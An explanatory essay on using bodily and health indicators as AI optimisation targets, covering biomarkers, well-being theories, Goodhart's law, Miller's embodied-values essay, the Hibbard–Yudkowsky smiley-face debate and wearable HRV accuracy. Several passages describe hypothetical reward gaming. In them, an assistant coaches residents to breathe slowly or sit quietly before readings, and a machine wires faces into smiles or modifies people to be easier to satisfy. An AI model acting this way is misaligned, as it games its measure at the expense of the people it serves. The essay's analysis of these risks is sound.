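# Can bodily and health indicators serve as a target for AI systems promoting human welfare?

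## Health indicators, well-being and optimisation: the basic ideas

A health indicator is a measurement that gives information about some aspect of the health of a person or population. Examples include blood pressure, the hours of sleep that a watch records, the rate of heart attacks in a city and the years of healthy life that a newborn can expect. Doctors and public health agencies have long used such measures to find illness and judge treatments. They might also be useful in artificial intelligence. A system meant to promote human welfare needs a target, which is a quantity to increase, but no instrument measures welfare directly. Its designers must therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare. Health indicators are an obvious candidate because the body is fairly easy to measure and nearly everyone wants a healthy one.

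Suppose a town gives an AI assistant the job of improving its residents' lives. The assistant can send messages, book appointments and advise the council, but its only information about the residents comes from their medical records, watches and fitness bands. This set-up is artificial, but its parts exist. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that users in the United States could connect medical records and Apple Health to ChatGPT. *NudgeRank* (Chiam, Lim and Teredesai, 2024) describes a system that sends personalised health prompts to more than 1.1 million users of a government app in Singapore.

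### The ladder of indicators

Several kinds of quantity lie between the readings from a device on someone's wrist and a good life. The table lists them for a retired bus driver in the town, from easiest to hardest to record.

| Rung | What it is | The bus driver's case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signal | The raw output of a device | The pressure waves that a cuff picks up in her arm |
| Biomarker | A measured bodily characteristic | A blood pressure of 155 over 95 |
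| Clinical outcome | How she feels, functions or survives | Whether she has a stroke, and whether she can walk afterwards |
| Health-adjusted life-year | Length of life multiplied by a value for the state of health | Ten years in a state worth 0.8 come to eight |
| Self-reported well-being | Her own rating of her feelings or her life | Six out of ten |
| What she values | The things she cares about on reflection | Staying in her own house and looking after her grandson |

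Medicine formally distinguishes biomarkers from clinical outcomes. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and medical research agency, defines a biomarker as a characteristic that indicates normal biology, disease or the response to a treatment. The definition expressly excludes measures of how a person feels, functions or survives, which are clinical outcomes.

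People treat measures of behaviour as measures of health without noticing. Chiam and colleagues report a 6.17% rise in daily steps and 7.61% more exercise minutes as improvements in "health outcomes", but steps are behaviour that a sensor counts. For a patient learning to walk again after a hip operation, they come close to a measure of functioning. For a healthy 30-year-old office worker, a few hundred extra steps are at most a reason to hope for better health decades later. *Evaluating PEARL* (Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar project more plainly, as a trial of how exercise prompts in the Fitbit app affect step count.

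Wilson and Cleary's 1995 model of quality of life runs from biological measurements to symptoms, then to functioning, perceived health and finally overall quality of life. *How non-functioning pituitary adenomas can affect health-related quality of life* describes the model as a continuum from the cell to the person in a social setting, but cautions that the relation between biology and symptoms is complex. There is decent evidence for the separate links. *A systematic review of the application of Wilson and Cleary* counts eleven studies that support the link from biology to symptoms, twenty for symptoms to functioning and sixteen for functioning to perceived health. Among patients with HIV/AIDS, symptoms explained 49% of the variation in functioning.

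That is a strong result by the standards of the field, but it still leaves half the variation unexplained. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, since 0.7² = 0.49. If all five steps on the bus driver's ladder had this strength, and each rung depended only on the one below, the correlations would multiply in a simple linear model. The sensor signal would then correlate with what she values at 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and would account for roughly 3% of the variation in it. These strengths are invented, and the step from a cuff's pressure waves to a blood pressure reading is surely much tighter. But several fairly strong correlations in sequence can still produce a weak one overall. Correlation also doesn't show what happens when someone deliberately changes a lower rung. Some drugs have improved a marker and harmed the patient.

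The town's assistant has the signals and the biomarkers, and it can compute health-adjusted life-years if somebody supplies the values for the health states. It has only some of the clinical outcomes, because some symptoms are known only to the patient, and the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group accepts that only the patient's own report can measure those. If the bus driver never mentions her pain to a doctor, it will not appear in her record.

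Health records can miss even events that seem easy to count, such as strokes. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, retell a case from Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who looked for the entries in electronic medical records that best predicted a later stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The data recorded a stroke only if the person had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and been given a billing code for stroke, so the model had largely picked out the people who use a lot of health care. An assistant working from the town's records would have the same trouble with any resident who cannot take a morning off to see a doctor.

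### Three accounts of well-being

People disagree about what belongs at the top of the ladder, so better instruments alone are not enough there. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something that is good only as a means to something else. In everyday speech, "well-being" tends to suggest health, as in the name of a clinic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, health may be part of well-being but is not plausibly all of it. Theories of what else it includes fall into three families.

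Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, so they value health only as a means. Illness is bad because it hurts, frightens people and cuts short lives that they would have enjoyed, and raised blood pressure that never led to any of this would not matter. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that they were unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experience. Hedonists can reply that the refusal is a useful instinct, since people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, but is not evidence about what well-being is. The dispute is unsettled, but the example also matters for bodily measures. A good enough machine could keep its occupant's heart, blood and sleep in perfect order, so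 anyone who thinks that her life has gone badly must accept that this could not be detected from those measurements.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. On this view, health is a very common preference, stronger in some people than in others, and most people want it partly for the sake of other things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory is now dominant because of economics, since pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare, whereas choices can be observed. Bodily data are attractive for much the same reason. The difficulty with the theory is that satisfying some desires seems worthless. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a powerful desire for another dose every morning, with a free supply for life. If well-being is the total of satisfied desires, taking up the drug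 improves a life. Desire theorists reply by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that theories based on life satisfaction are a version of desire theory, which would place the bus driver's six out of ten closer to desire theory than to hedonism.

Defenders of the remaining family, objective list theories, name several things that are good for people, such as knowledge and friendship, and do not reduce them to pleasure or satisfied desire. Some lists include health, but the psychologist Martin Seligman's consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) draws on a scheme of six domains. Five are valuable in themselves: happiness, physical and mental health,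 meaning, character and social relationships. The sixth, financial security, is a means to the other five. Critics find such lists élitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some theorists therefore add the condition that the goods on the list benefit people only when they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

Suppose the bus driver's tablets make her dizzy, and she stops taking them so that she can safely carry her grandson. A hedonist would weigh her enjoyment now against the worry and suffering of a possible stroke. A desire theorist would ask what she wants once she understands the risk, and a list theorist would weigh health against family ties. They might well reach different answers, but all of them need to know about the grandson, and the assistant has only a record that her blood pressure went up in March.

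The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) argues in *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* that health matters to people partly for reasons other than its effect on their well-being. Illness can stop people from pursuing their aims, including aims that would have done them no good. For example, a young man too ill to join the army may be better off for it, even though he was committed to the fight. A health agency may therefore have good reason to track health for its own sake. That differs from what the town asked for, which was better lives.

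### Four uses of an indicator

The town could use a blood pressure figure in four ways. It could monitor the figure, with a nurse checking the town's average every month for signs of trouble while the assistant helps residents with whatever they bring. It could test the assistant by switching it on in half the neighbourhoods for a year and comparing blood pressure in the two halves. It could set a limit, so that the assistant pursues some other goal but must drop any plan likely to push a resident's blood pressure above a certain level. Or it could have the assistant maximise a score for healthy blood pressure, by searching for whatever actions raise that score the most and carrying them out.

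An indicator can be monitored, used as a limit, used as a test or maximised, and these uses differ in how much it influences the assistant's choices. Monitoring has no influence until a human intervenes. A limit matters only when a plan comes near the threshold. Testing has more influence than it seems to, because designers who repeat the test and keep the best-scoring version each time are slowly maximising the indicator. When the assistant itself maximises the indicator, every choice depends on it. Using health indicators as a target for AI means maximising them, so evidence that an indicator is good for monitoring does not show whether it can serve as a target.

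Real systems combine the four uses. NudgeRank collects steps, exercise and other readings from fitness trackers to keep its information on each user current, which is a form of watching. It ranks possible messages by the rating it predicts the user will give them, so it optimises something closer to approval than to health. A daily cap on messages acts as a limit. Chiam and colleagues then use step counts again to test the system.

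Medicine has rough counterparts for three of these uses. Doctors measure a monitoring biomarker repeatedly to follow a disease, and a safety biomarker to detect signs that a treatment is toxic. When researchers test a drug, they may measure a surrogate endpoint in place of a clinical outcome. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls a biomarker "fit-for-purpose" when its validation is sufficient for its proposed use. AI designers would do well to apply the same standard, since an indicator that reliably warns a nurse may be a bad target for an optimiser.

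Optimisation is central to how AI systems are built. To train a neural network, engineers adjust its internal numbers to make a cost function, a formula that scores its errors, as small as possible. Thomas and Uminsky observe that the measure is the target by definition. Ruan and colleagues want human flourishing to become the main test of AI's success, but they propose their own measure for appraising and monitoring systems, not as a ready-made reward function, the score that a learning system is trained to raise. They also want the measure tested in trials before anyone relies on it where the stakes are high.

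### Why health measures tempt designers

Health data are cheap to collect. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) points out that wearable devices produce them passively and continuously. A survey of a town's happiness, by contrast, costs money each time and annoys people. Health data are also objective, at least in the sense that a blood pressure cuff gives much the same reading whoever uses it.

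Bodily indicators are hard to falsify through conversation, which matters more when the AI system being judged works by talking to people. An assistant that had to raise residents' reported satisfaction could flatter them or ask the question just after good news, but flattery would not change the result of a kidney function test. Bodily readings can still be falsified in other ways, such as when a resident with a step goal straps their activity tracker to a dog.

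Health is also easier to compare between people. Hausman notes that two people in the same health state are equally healthy, while nobody has a clear method for comparing their well-being or the strength of their preferences. But he also stresses that health has many dimensions with no common unit, so ranking two different states requires somebody to put a value on each. The same health state can also be worse for one person than for another. Hausman reports the philosopher John Broome's view that asthma is less bad for someone in good housing and blindness less bad for someone with access to the internet. The assistant would rate two asthmatic residents with identical charts as equally well off, even if one of them lived in a damp flat.

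The strongest attraction of using health indicators as a target is probably that people agree health matters. A council that could never settle on a definition of the good life can easily agree that fewer strokes would be better. All three accounts of well-being have some place for health, so they all support giving it some weight. That doesn't justify making health a system's only target, which would give no weight to anything else.

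### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to represent once someone makes it a target. Optimising for the measure favours any action that improves it, including actions that do nothing for what it represents.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975. Central banks had picked monetary figures with a stable relationship to inflation and tried to control inflation through them, but in most cases the relationship broke down. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) quotes Goodhart's original wording, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

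Health care has its own examples that don't involve AI. In the 2000s, England set targets for waiting times in hospital emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky, citing a study by Bevan and Hood, report that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to find extra emergency staff, kept patients waiting in ambulances, and put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but 69% of patients surveyed said they had been.

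The town's assistant could fail in the same way without bad intentions. If its target is the average blood pressure in the data, it can help people eat better and take their tablets. It can also learn that readings are lower when it reminds residents to sit quietly first, or that the average improves when the sickest residents get so many messages that they take their devices off. The amount of damage depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

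## Proposals to align AI with the body

The town's council had practical reasons for using bodily data, since they are cheap and hardly anyone objects to preventing strokes. A few writers go further and argue that an AI system must attend to the body because people can't fully say what is good for them. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued this in his 2022 essay *Brain-over-body biases, and the embodied value problem in AI alignment*. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, and Miller thinks researchers have looked for those values almost entirely in the brain.

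### Miller's argument

The body holds its temperature, blood sugar and acidity within narrow ranges and corrects them when they drift. A thermostat does much the same for a house, and most people are comfortable saying it has a goal, although it feels nothing. Miller argues that the body's regulatory systems have goals in the same sense, except that they evolved rather than being designed. He calls these goals embodied values and thinks biologists can infer them from what the body does, much as economists infer a shopper's preferences from what she buys.

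The brain knows very little about the body's hormones and tissue repair, so people had to dissect corpses and run experiments to learn what their own organs do. Miller imagines a species whose brains are fully aware of every hormone and every repair to every tissue. An AI that served the conscious wishes of such creatures would serve their bodies too.

The usual ways of teaching human values to a machine will therefore miss the embodied ones. Researchers ask people what they want, or have the machine infer it from what they do. Both methods depend on speech and voluntary movement, which the brain controls. Miller concludes that an AI would need sensors on or in the body and a detailed knowledge of evolutionary medicine, which explains bodily processes by the problems of survival and reproduction that they evolved to solve. He leaves open whether the AI should also be able to adjust people's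 hormones or drugs directly. If this medical knowledge takes longer to acquire than human-level AI takes to build, he adds, developers will have to wait for it or fail at alignment.

His most persuasive examples involve machines that can hurt people. A woman training for a jiu-jitsu competition tells a robot sparring partner to come at her as hard as it can. She doesn't mean it, and she couldn't tell the robot how much force would break her elbow. A self-driving car that can't avoid a crash may still have some control over how it crashes, and it would choose better with data showing that a passenger had recently had a hip replacement. In both examples the machine needs facts about a body that the person may be unable to supply. But those facts help the machine carry out wishes the person already has, such as training without injury. The examples therefore show that bodily data is useful information,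 which is a weaker claim than that the body has values of its own.

Miller also points out that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and 0.5% of its cells, so an AI aligned only with the brain might leave 99% of the person unrepresented. This is rhetoric more than argument, because if tissues counted in proportion to their weight, an average adult's fat would count many times more than the brain.

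### Does the body have values?

Regulation by itself doesn't make anything valuable, since turning down a thermostat doesn't harm it. Ryan Dobson, who commented on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, granted that a thermostat has goals, but not that it understands them. He argued that the body matters only because a person's experience depends on it, which is roughly the hedonist's view of health.

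In a reply to a reader on the forum LessWrong, Miller distinguished between projecting purposes onto lifeless matter and recognising adaptations that evolved to promote survival and reproduction. He wrote that the purposes of such adaptations are "not just in the mind of the beholder". He is right that hearts pumped blood long before anyone knew what they were for. But this is a fact about why hearts exist, and it does not show whether the pumping is good for the person.

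The systems that regulate and protect the body can also harm it. In people who have had high blood pressure for years, the reflexes that steady the pressure adjust to the higher level and hold it there. If the retired bus driver's body has revealed a preference, it may be for a blood pressure close to 155 over 95. Without immunosuppressive drugs, a kidney transplant patient's immune system will attack the organ that keeps her alive. Miller could reply that these systems are misfiring in conditions they did not evolve for, and that the value lies in what they evolved to achieve, such as survival. This is reasonable, but it makes the whole case depend on whether the things they evolved to achieve are worth having.

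There isn't much reason to think that the body's evolved goals are good, at least from the person's point of view. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants. Miller accepts this, and suggests that from an evolutionary perspective an AI should perhaps serve the genes in the ovaries and testes, since the rest of the body exists to pass them on. But a woman who takes the contraceptive pill, for example, is usually glad to suppress one of her body's most elaborate functions. Evolved interests within one body can also conflict, as those of a mother and fetus do during pregnancy.

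Philosophers have used the evolutionary origins of values to cast doubt on them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments imply for AI. The usual argument is that selection would have given people certain values whether or not those values were correct, so having them is poor evidence that they are. This also counts against conscious values, because fear and ambition evolved too. The argument shows only that a value's having evolved is no reason to trust it, not that the brain is a better guide than the body.

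An AI that copied the body would keep a reading such as blood sugar within a range, because it can be too low as well as too high. Some designers of AI goals have borrowed this idea. So even if the body had values, an AI aligned with them would not obviously need to maximise anything.

### When body and mind disagree

Miller gives several examples in which the body seems to be a better guide to a person's welfare than the mind. A teenage girl with anorexia tells her AI assistant that she is overweight and shouldn't eat today, while her heart is slowing and the salts in her blood are dangerously out of balance. A student who has failed his classes and lost his girlfriend wants to kill himself, although every organ except his brain is, as Miller puts it, in favour of his living. An assistant that simply carried out their stated wishes would help both to die.

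Miller also acknowledges cases in which he thinks we might well want an AI to respect the mind's decision over the body's interests. Someone with a terminal illness and severe pain may want to die while her body keeps working to survive, and many countries let people refuse treatment in advance through a living will. Firefighters and volunteers in dangerous medical trials risk their bodies for other people. Miller offers no rule for telling these cases apart from the student's case.

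Distinguishing momentary wishes from considered ones would supply such a rule. The student's wish comes out of a terrible week, and he would probably reject it if he could see his life a year later. The dying patient may have held hers for months and discussed it with her family. An assistant that followed considered wishes would urge the student to get help and respect the patient's living will, and it would need no bodily data to do so. Desire theorists who count only fully informed desires already draw this distinction. The same distinction covers Miller's milder example of a brain that wants doughnuts and a body that would do better on leafy greens. The taste for sugar is also an evolved adaptation, and gut hormones help drive hunger, so the conflict is between present appetite and later health rather than between brain and body.

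Anorexia is a harder case, because it can last for years and the wish to be thin can become as settled as any other. Anyone who wants to override that wish must argue that the illness has distorted the patient's judgement, or that her health matters whatever she wants, as some objective list theorists believe. Anorexia is therefore a difficulty for accounts based on wishes, but neither argument requires her body to want anything.

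Miller's case is strongest for people who can't express a wish, such as infants, patients under anaesthetic and people in a coma. A feverish baby has no considered view about antibiotics, and her temperature and breathing may be the best evidence anyone has of how she is doing. An AI that learned only from speech and choices would have nothing to learn from. But these readings are evidence about her welfare and don't settle what it consists of. If a patient will never wake from a coma, her steady pulse shows that her body still works, but hedonists and list theorists could disagree about whether she benefits from being kept alive.

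Dobson also doubted that alignment must wait for a complete science of the body. An AI with a general instruction to protect the body, as something vital to a person's experience, could learn the details later. The sparring robot could be cautious or refuse to fight. This seems right for many everyday risks, though caution is less useful for a surgical robot that has to cut somewhere.

On LessWrong, Miller agreed that alignment researchers don't intend to write human values into machines by hand. But he asked how researchers who rely on a general method of learning values will know that it works for every type of value if they haven't considered what the types are. Considering the types is good practical advice even for someone who rejects embodied values. Before the town switches on its assistant, the council should find out how it would respond to a resident who has stopped eating.

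### Rewarding a machine for smiles

Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* that future machines should love all humans. He thought written laws would not ensure this, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes. He suggested starting with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned ability into more powerful machines as the source of their reward, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. The machines could also learn to predict measures of quality of life, including health and wealth, and treat those as rewards too.

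Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

In a 2003 mailing-list exchange with Hibbard, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that a euphoria drug would satisfy Hibbard's proposed reward, as would vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. He argued that the machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was describing a crude reflex, and that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, friends, shelter and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered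 replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard called the scenario contradictory in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) because it assumed a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as people would want. Any competent machine can see that a smiley and a face are different, but whether it counts both as smiles depends on the rule it has learned, and the training examples don't determine that rule. His essay *Magical Categories* illustrates how many rules are possible. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2 to the power of 2^65,536 ways to divide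 them into smiles and non-smiles. Each division is a possible rule. If the training set contains human smiles, frowns, cats and boats but no molecular smileys, a rule that counts the smileys as smiles fits the data as well as one that doesn't. More computing power doesn't help, because the missing information is about what people want and isn't in the pictures.

Hibbard countered that people constantly rely on each other to classify things the same way, and that nearly everyone agrees a smiley isn't a human being. A machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this consensus. He has turned out to be largely right about ordinary cases, since current AI systems easily distinguish a cartoon smile from a person. But a machine trying to maximise its reward has an incentive to create very unusual cases, and people have no consensus yet about things nobody has imagined.

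Better recognition of smiles would not have fixed the proposal. Even if the machine's concept of a smile matched Hibbard's perfectly, as *Magical Categories* goes on to suppose, a sufficiently powerful machine could wire real human faces into permanent smiles. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, made a similar point about the brain, asking why the machine wouldn't find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the reward should be the expression of long-term life satisfaction, which most people would look for in an active life with love and meaningful work, not in someone with a permanently stimulated brain. Powell still disagreed, writing that he would leave people's brains alone because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas the machine's only goal was to make them happy.

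By then Hibbard had already dropped the part of his original plan in which engineers fixed in advance how the machine would recognize happiness. He proposed that the machine keep relearning this from people. He also wanted it to give anyone who died the lowest possible happiness score, so that it gained nothing by killing miserable people, and to give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky compared these changes to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

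Six years later, Hibbard withdrew the idea in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He now accepted that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He credited others with describing the general problem and still maintained that the smiley-face argument was wrong, though he considered it moot. But the error he admitted is very close to the objections about wired faces and pleasure centres.

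Hibbard's replacement, presented the same year in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, was a two-stage design. According to a later note, *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, the first agent learns about the world without acting in it. The second agent, which does act, takes over only once there is a model of each person's preferences, and it keeps updating those models. Hibbard thus ended up with the approach that Miller would later criticise, in which the machine learns what people value from its interactions with them.

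The withdrawn proposal is also relevant to the town. Blood pressure readings are hard to change through flattery, but this protects the council only if the assistant can do nothing but talk. An assistant that can change the body itself, for example by adjusting prescriptions, could produce the target reading without making the resident any better off.

### The Hume Initiative's measures

The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* takes a more cautious approach to using bodily signs. It is part of a set of guidelines for "empathic AI", meaning systems that interpret and respond to people's emotions. The guidelines treat self-report as the most direct measure of well-being, because well-being is subjective. They also list objective proxies that developers can use alongside it. The self-report measures and the objective proxies are each divided into three tiers. The table shows the objective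 proxies that concern the body.

| Tier | Bodily proxies | The guidelines' advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1: day-to-day | Facial expressions, laughter, tone of voice, movement | Judge them by the social setting, and combine them with self-reports |
| 2: longer term | Rates of illness, injury and death; sleep quality; inflammatory cytokines, cholesterol and blood pressure | Use them to accompany self-reports, especially those closely linked to emotional well-being |
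| 3: less direct | Pupil dilation, sweating, heart rate variability | Interpret them with care, because they depend heavily on context |

The Hume Initiative singles out sleep and cytokines (proteins that carry signals between cells, some of which promote inflammation) as health measures closely linked to how people feel. Yet its guidelines rank smiles and laughter, the signals Hibbard wanted to use, above every measure of physical health. The Initiative addresses part of the problem by considering whether an expression suits its setting. Someone at a funeral ought to look sad, and people who choose a horror film want to be frightened, so a system should not try to keep everyone smiling.

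The guidelines allow developers to optimise for well-being, but call for several complementary measures, particularly where the risks are high, and advise against improving one at the expense of another. They also recommend controlled experiments before release, since correlations alone can't show an algorithm's effect. Developers should continue monitoring after release, with requirements that increase with the risk and the number of users. A high-risk application with more than a million daily users should track at least four measures every day in at least 10,000 randomly chosen users, and publish the anonymised results. At least two of the four must come from the top tier, so a developer could not meet this standard with blood tests and sleep records alone.

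This is much safer than a single reward, mainly because self-reports can reveal a problem that the bodily measures miss. But a drug that made people calm, cheerful and well rested could improve the self-reports, facial expressions and sleep records together, and the developers would have to notice for themselves that the users had stopped seeing their friends.

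## What wearable and laboratory measurements say about a person's state

The Hume Initiative placed heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in time between successive heartbeats, in the lowest tier of its bodily measures. Makers of watches and rings give it a much bigger role. In September, Apple (2026) announced more frequent HRV readings and a daily readiness score. If the town's assistant had to judge how residents were doing from wrist-worn devices, it would probably rely on HRV more than anything else.

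### From heartbeats to a number

Sympathetic nerves speed up the heart when the body faces a demand, and parasympathetic nerves slow it down at rest. The heart also beats a little faster as a person breathes in and slower as they breathe out. Physiologists usually take high variability in heart rate at rest as a sign that the parasympathetic nerves are active.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and it times each beat precisely. Suppose the retired bus driver's ECG shows five beats, separated by intervals of 780, 820, 780 and 820 milliseconds (ms). The average is 800 ms, or 75 beats a minute. Two formulas are in common use:

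- SDNN is the standard deviation of the intervals between normal beats. Each of her intervals is 20 ms from the average, so her SDNN is 20 ms.
- RMSSD is the root mean square of successive differences. Her intervals change by +40, −40 and +40 ms. Each change squared is 1,600, the average of the squares is 1,600, and the square root of that is 40 ms.

If the same intervals came in the order 780, 780, 820, 820, her SDNN would still be 20 ms, but the changes between intervals would be 0, +40 and 0, and her RMSSD would fall to √(1,600/3), or about 23 ms. RMSSD responds to quick changes from one beat to the next, which come mostly from the parasympathetic nerves, while SDNN also reflects slow drifts. The cardiologist Eric Topol (2026), in *The Big Holes in Wearable Heart Rate Variability And Readiness Scores*, notes that Apple has relied on SDNN and nearly all its competitors on RMSSD. Two devices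 can therefore show different figures for the same night even when both work correctly.

### Reading the heart from the wrist

Most watches and rings track the heart at night by shining light, usually green, into the skin and measuring how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels, which then absorb more of the light. This method times the pulse's arrival at the wrist or finger, not the heart's electrical activity, so researchers call the result pulse rate variability to distinguish it from heart rate variability measured by ECG.

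The intervals between pulses differ from those between heartbeats because the time a pulse takes to arrive varies with blood pressure and the state of the arteries. A pulse wave also has a rounded peak, which is hard to time. Suppose the third pulse in the bus driver's first recording reaches her wrist 20 ms late. The intervals become 780, 840, 760 and 820 ms, and RMSSD rises from 40 to 67 ms. A real recording has thousands of beats, so one late pulse would hardly matter, but small errors in many of them would.

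In healthy people at rest, optical and ECG measurements of heart rate variability agree fairly well. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Photoplethysmography-Derived Pulse Rate Variability Compared with Electrocardiography-Derived Heart Rate Variability*, pooled ten studies and found that the average optical and ECG readings typically differed by 0.19 of a standard deviation for RMSSD and 0.13 for SDNN. These differences are small, but averages can match even when individual readings don't. If a sensor reads 20 ms too high for one person and 20 ms too low for another, the errors cancel out in the average. Xu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the two methods as interchangeable, or applying their figures to sleep, exercise or ordinary life.

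Readings from a device can correlate strongly with a reference measurement and still have large individual errors. *An observational study of the reliability and concurrent validity* tested devices on athletes and found a correlation of 0.95 between optical and ECG measurements of RMSSD. But 95% of the optical readings' errors were expected to fall between about 30 ms too low and 24 ms too high.

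Optical sensors work well during sleep because people lie still. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) compared consumer devices with a chest-strap ECG in 13 healthy adults over a total of 536 nights. The average error in heart rate variability was about 6% for the newest Oura ring, 8% for the Whoop band, 11% for a Garmin watch and 16% for a Polar watch. Two Whoop employees replied in *Accurate comparison of wearables requires contextual equivalence* (Grosicki and Presby, 2025) that a fair test must compare equivalent measurements. Their objection has merit because Whoop gives extra weight to the last period of deep sleep, while Dial and colleagues compared its figure with an average for the whole night. *Deriving Accurate Nocturnal Heart Rate, rMSSD and Frequency HRV* (Liang, Yilmaz and Soon, 2024) found strong agreement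 between the Oura ring and an ECG in both younger and older sleepers after poor-quality signal was filtered out.

Optical sensors agree less well with ECG among patients. Kantrowitz, Ben-David and colleagues (2025), in *Pulse rate variability is not the same as heart rate variability*, measured 931 people waiting for medical procedures, most of whom had at least one chronic illness. They sat nearly motionless for five to seven minutes wearing an armband with both ECG and optical sensors. Average RMSSD was 43 ms by ECG and 37 ms by optical sensor. The correlation between the two methods was only 0.75 for RMSSD and 0.84 for SDNN. The study's listed affiliations include the armband's manufacturer, but the finding is unfavourable to its optical sensor.

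The optical sensor gave low readings in people with chronic diseases, as Kantrowitz and colleagues stress, but their figures show a larger shortfall in people without them. RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability (HRV), was about 3 ms too low in patients with cardiovascular disease and almost 10 ms too low in the rest. Healthier people tend to have higher HRV, so these errors made the two groups look more alike than they were. An assistant comparing residents by their watch data would underestimate the difference between sick and healthy people.

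*Signal Quality Assessment and Reconstruction of PPG-Derived Signals* reviews experiments in which optical and electrical readings matched well at rest but agreed less during public speaking, conversation and exposure to cold. This makes it harder to infer emotions from a watch, because its optical readings are less reliable when the wearer is likely to be feeling something.

### What a low reading predicts

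Topol accepts in his review that low heart rate variability (HRV) is associated with higher mortality from heart disease and from all causes. Researchers have found this repeatedly over three decades, using ECGs rather than watches. Links to dementia, type 2 diabetes and mental illness are less certain. Topol also writes that there is no hard evidence that raising a person's HRV improves their health, which is his most important point for judging HRV as a target.

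Both statements can easily be true. Age, illness and lack of exercise lower HRV and also shorten lives, so low HRV can be a sign of poor health without causing it. In that case, a treatment that changed only HRV would not help the patient, which is a familiar problem with biomarkers. HRV is also easy to change. Breathing about six times a minute makes the swings in heart rate very large. Biofeedback trainers teach people to breathe at this rate, which may improve their mood and circulation somewhat. But an assistant rewarded for raising HRV could ask residents to breathe slowly whenever their watches took a reading.

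Topol also tracked his own HRV for a week with three wearable devices and a mattress sensor. The four devices gave different HRV levels and ranked the days differently. One person's week of data proves little, but the conflicting rankings are more worrying than the different levels because companies often advise wearers to ignore the absolute number and follow their own trend. That advice only works if the device gets the trend right.

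### Readiness scores and health ages

A readiness score combines HRV with other readings into one figure showing how well the wearer has recovered. Apple's runs from zero to ten and draws on recent activity, training load and vital signs, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Apple Watch Series 12 adds readiness score & AI audio*. Of fourteen similar scores from ten manufacturers, twelve use HRV, and no manufacturer publishes its formula. JMIR's *Decoding Heart Rate Variability Apps* reports, from an audit of 206 phone apps, that developers also often obscure how they calculate their composite scores.

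Somebody has to choose the formula's weights, and that choice can change the advice a person gets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bus driver gets 4 out of 10 for sleep, 5 for HRV and 9 for activity. A formula that weights these at 50%, 30% and 20% gives her 5.3. Swapping the weights for sleep and activity gives her 6.8. A device using the first formula would advise rest, while one using the second would rate her as fine, based on the same measurements. Poor sleep also tends to lower HRV, and according to an article from University College Dublin, many scores deduct points for both, so one bad night counts twice.

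Nobody has settled what a readiness score should predict, so it is hard to say which set of weights is right. Some companies market their scores as predictors of injury. Zucker reports in *Can Your Fitness Tracker Actually Predict an Injury?* that research has not found a straightforward link to injury, though the data can be useful for following trends.

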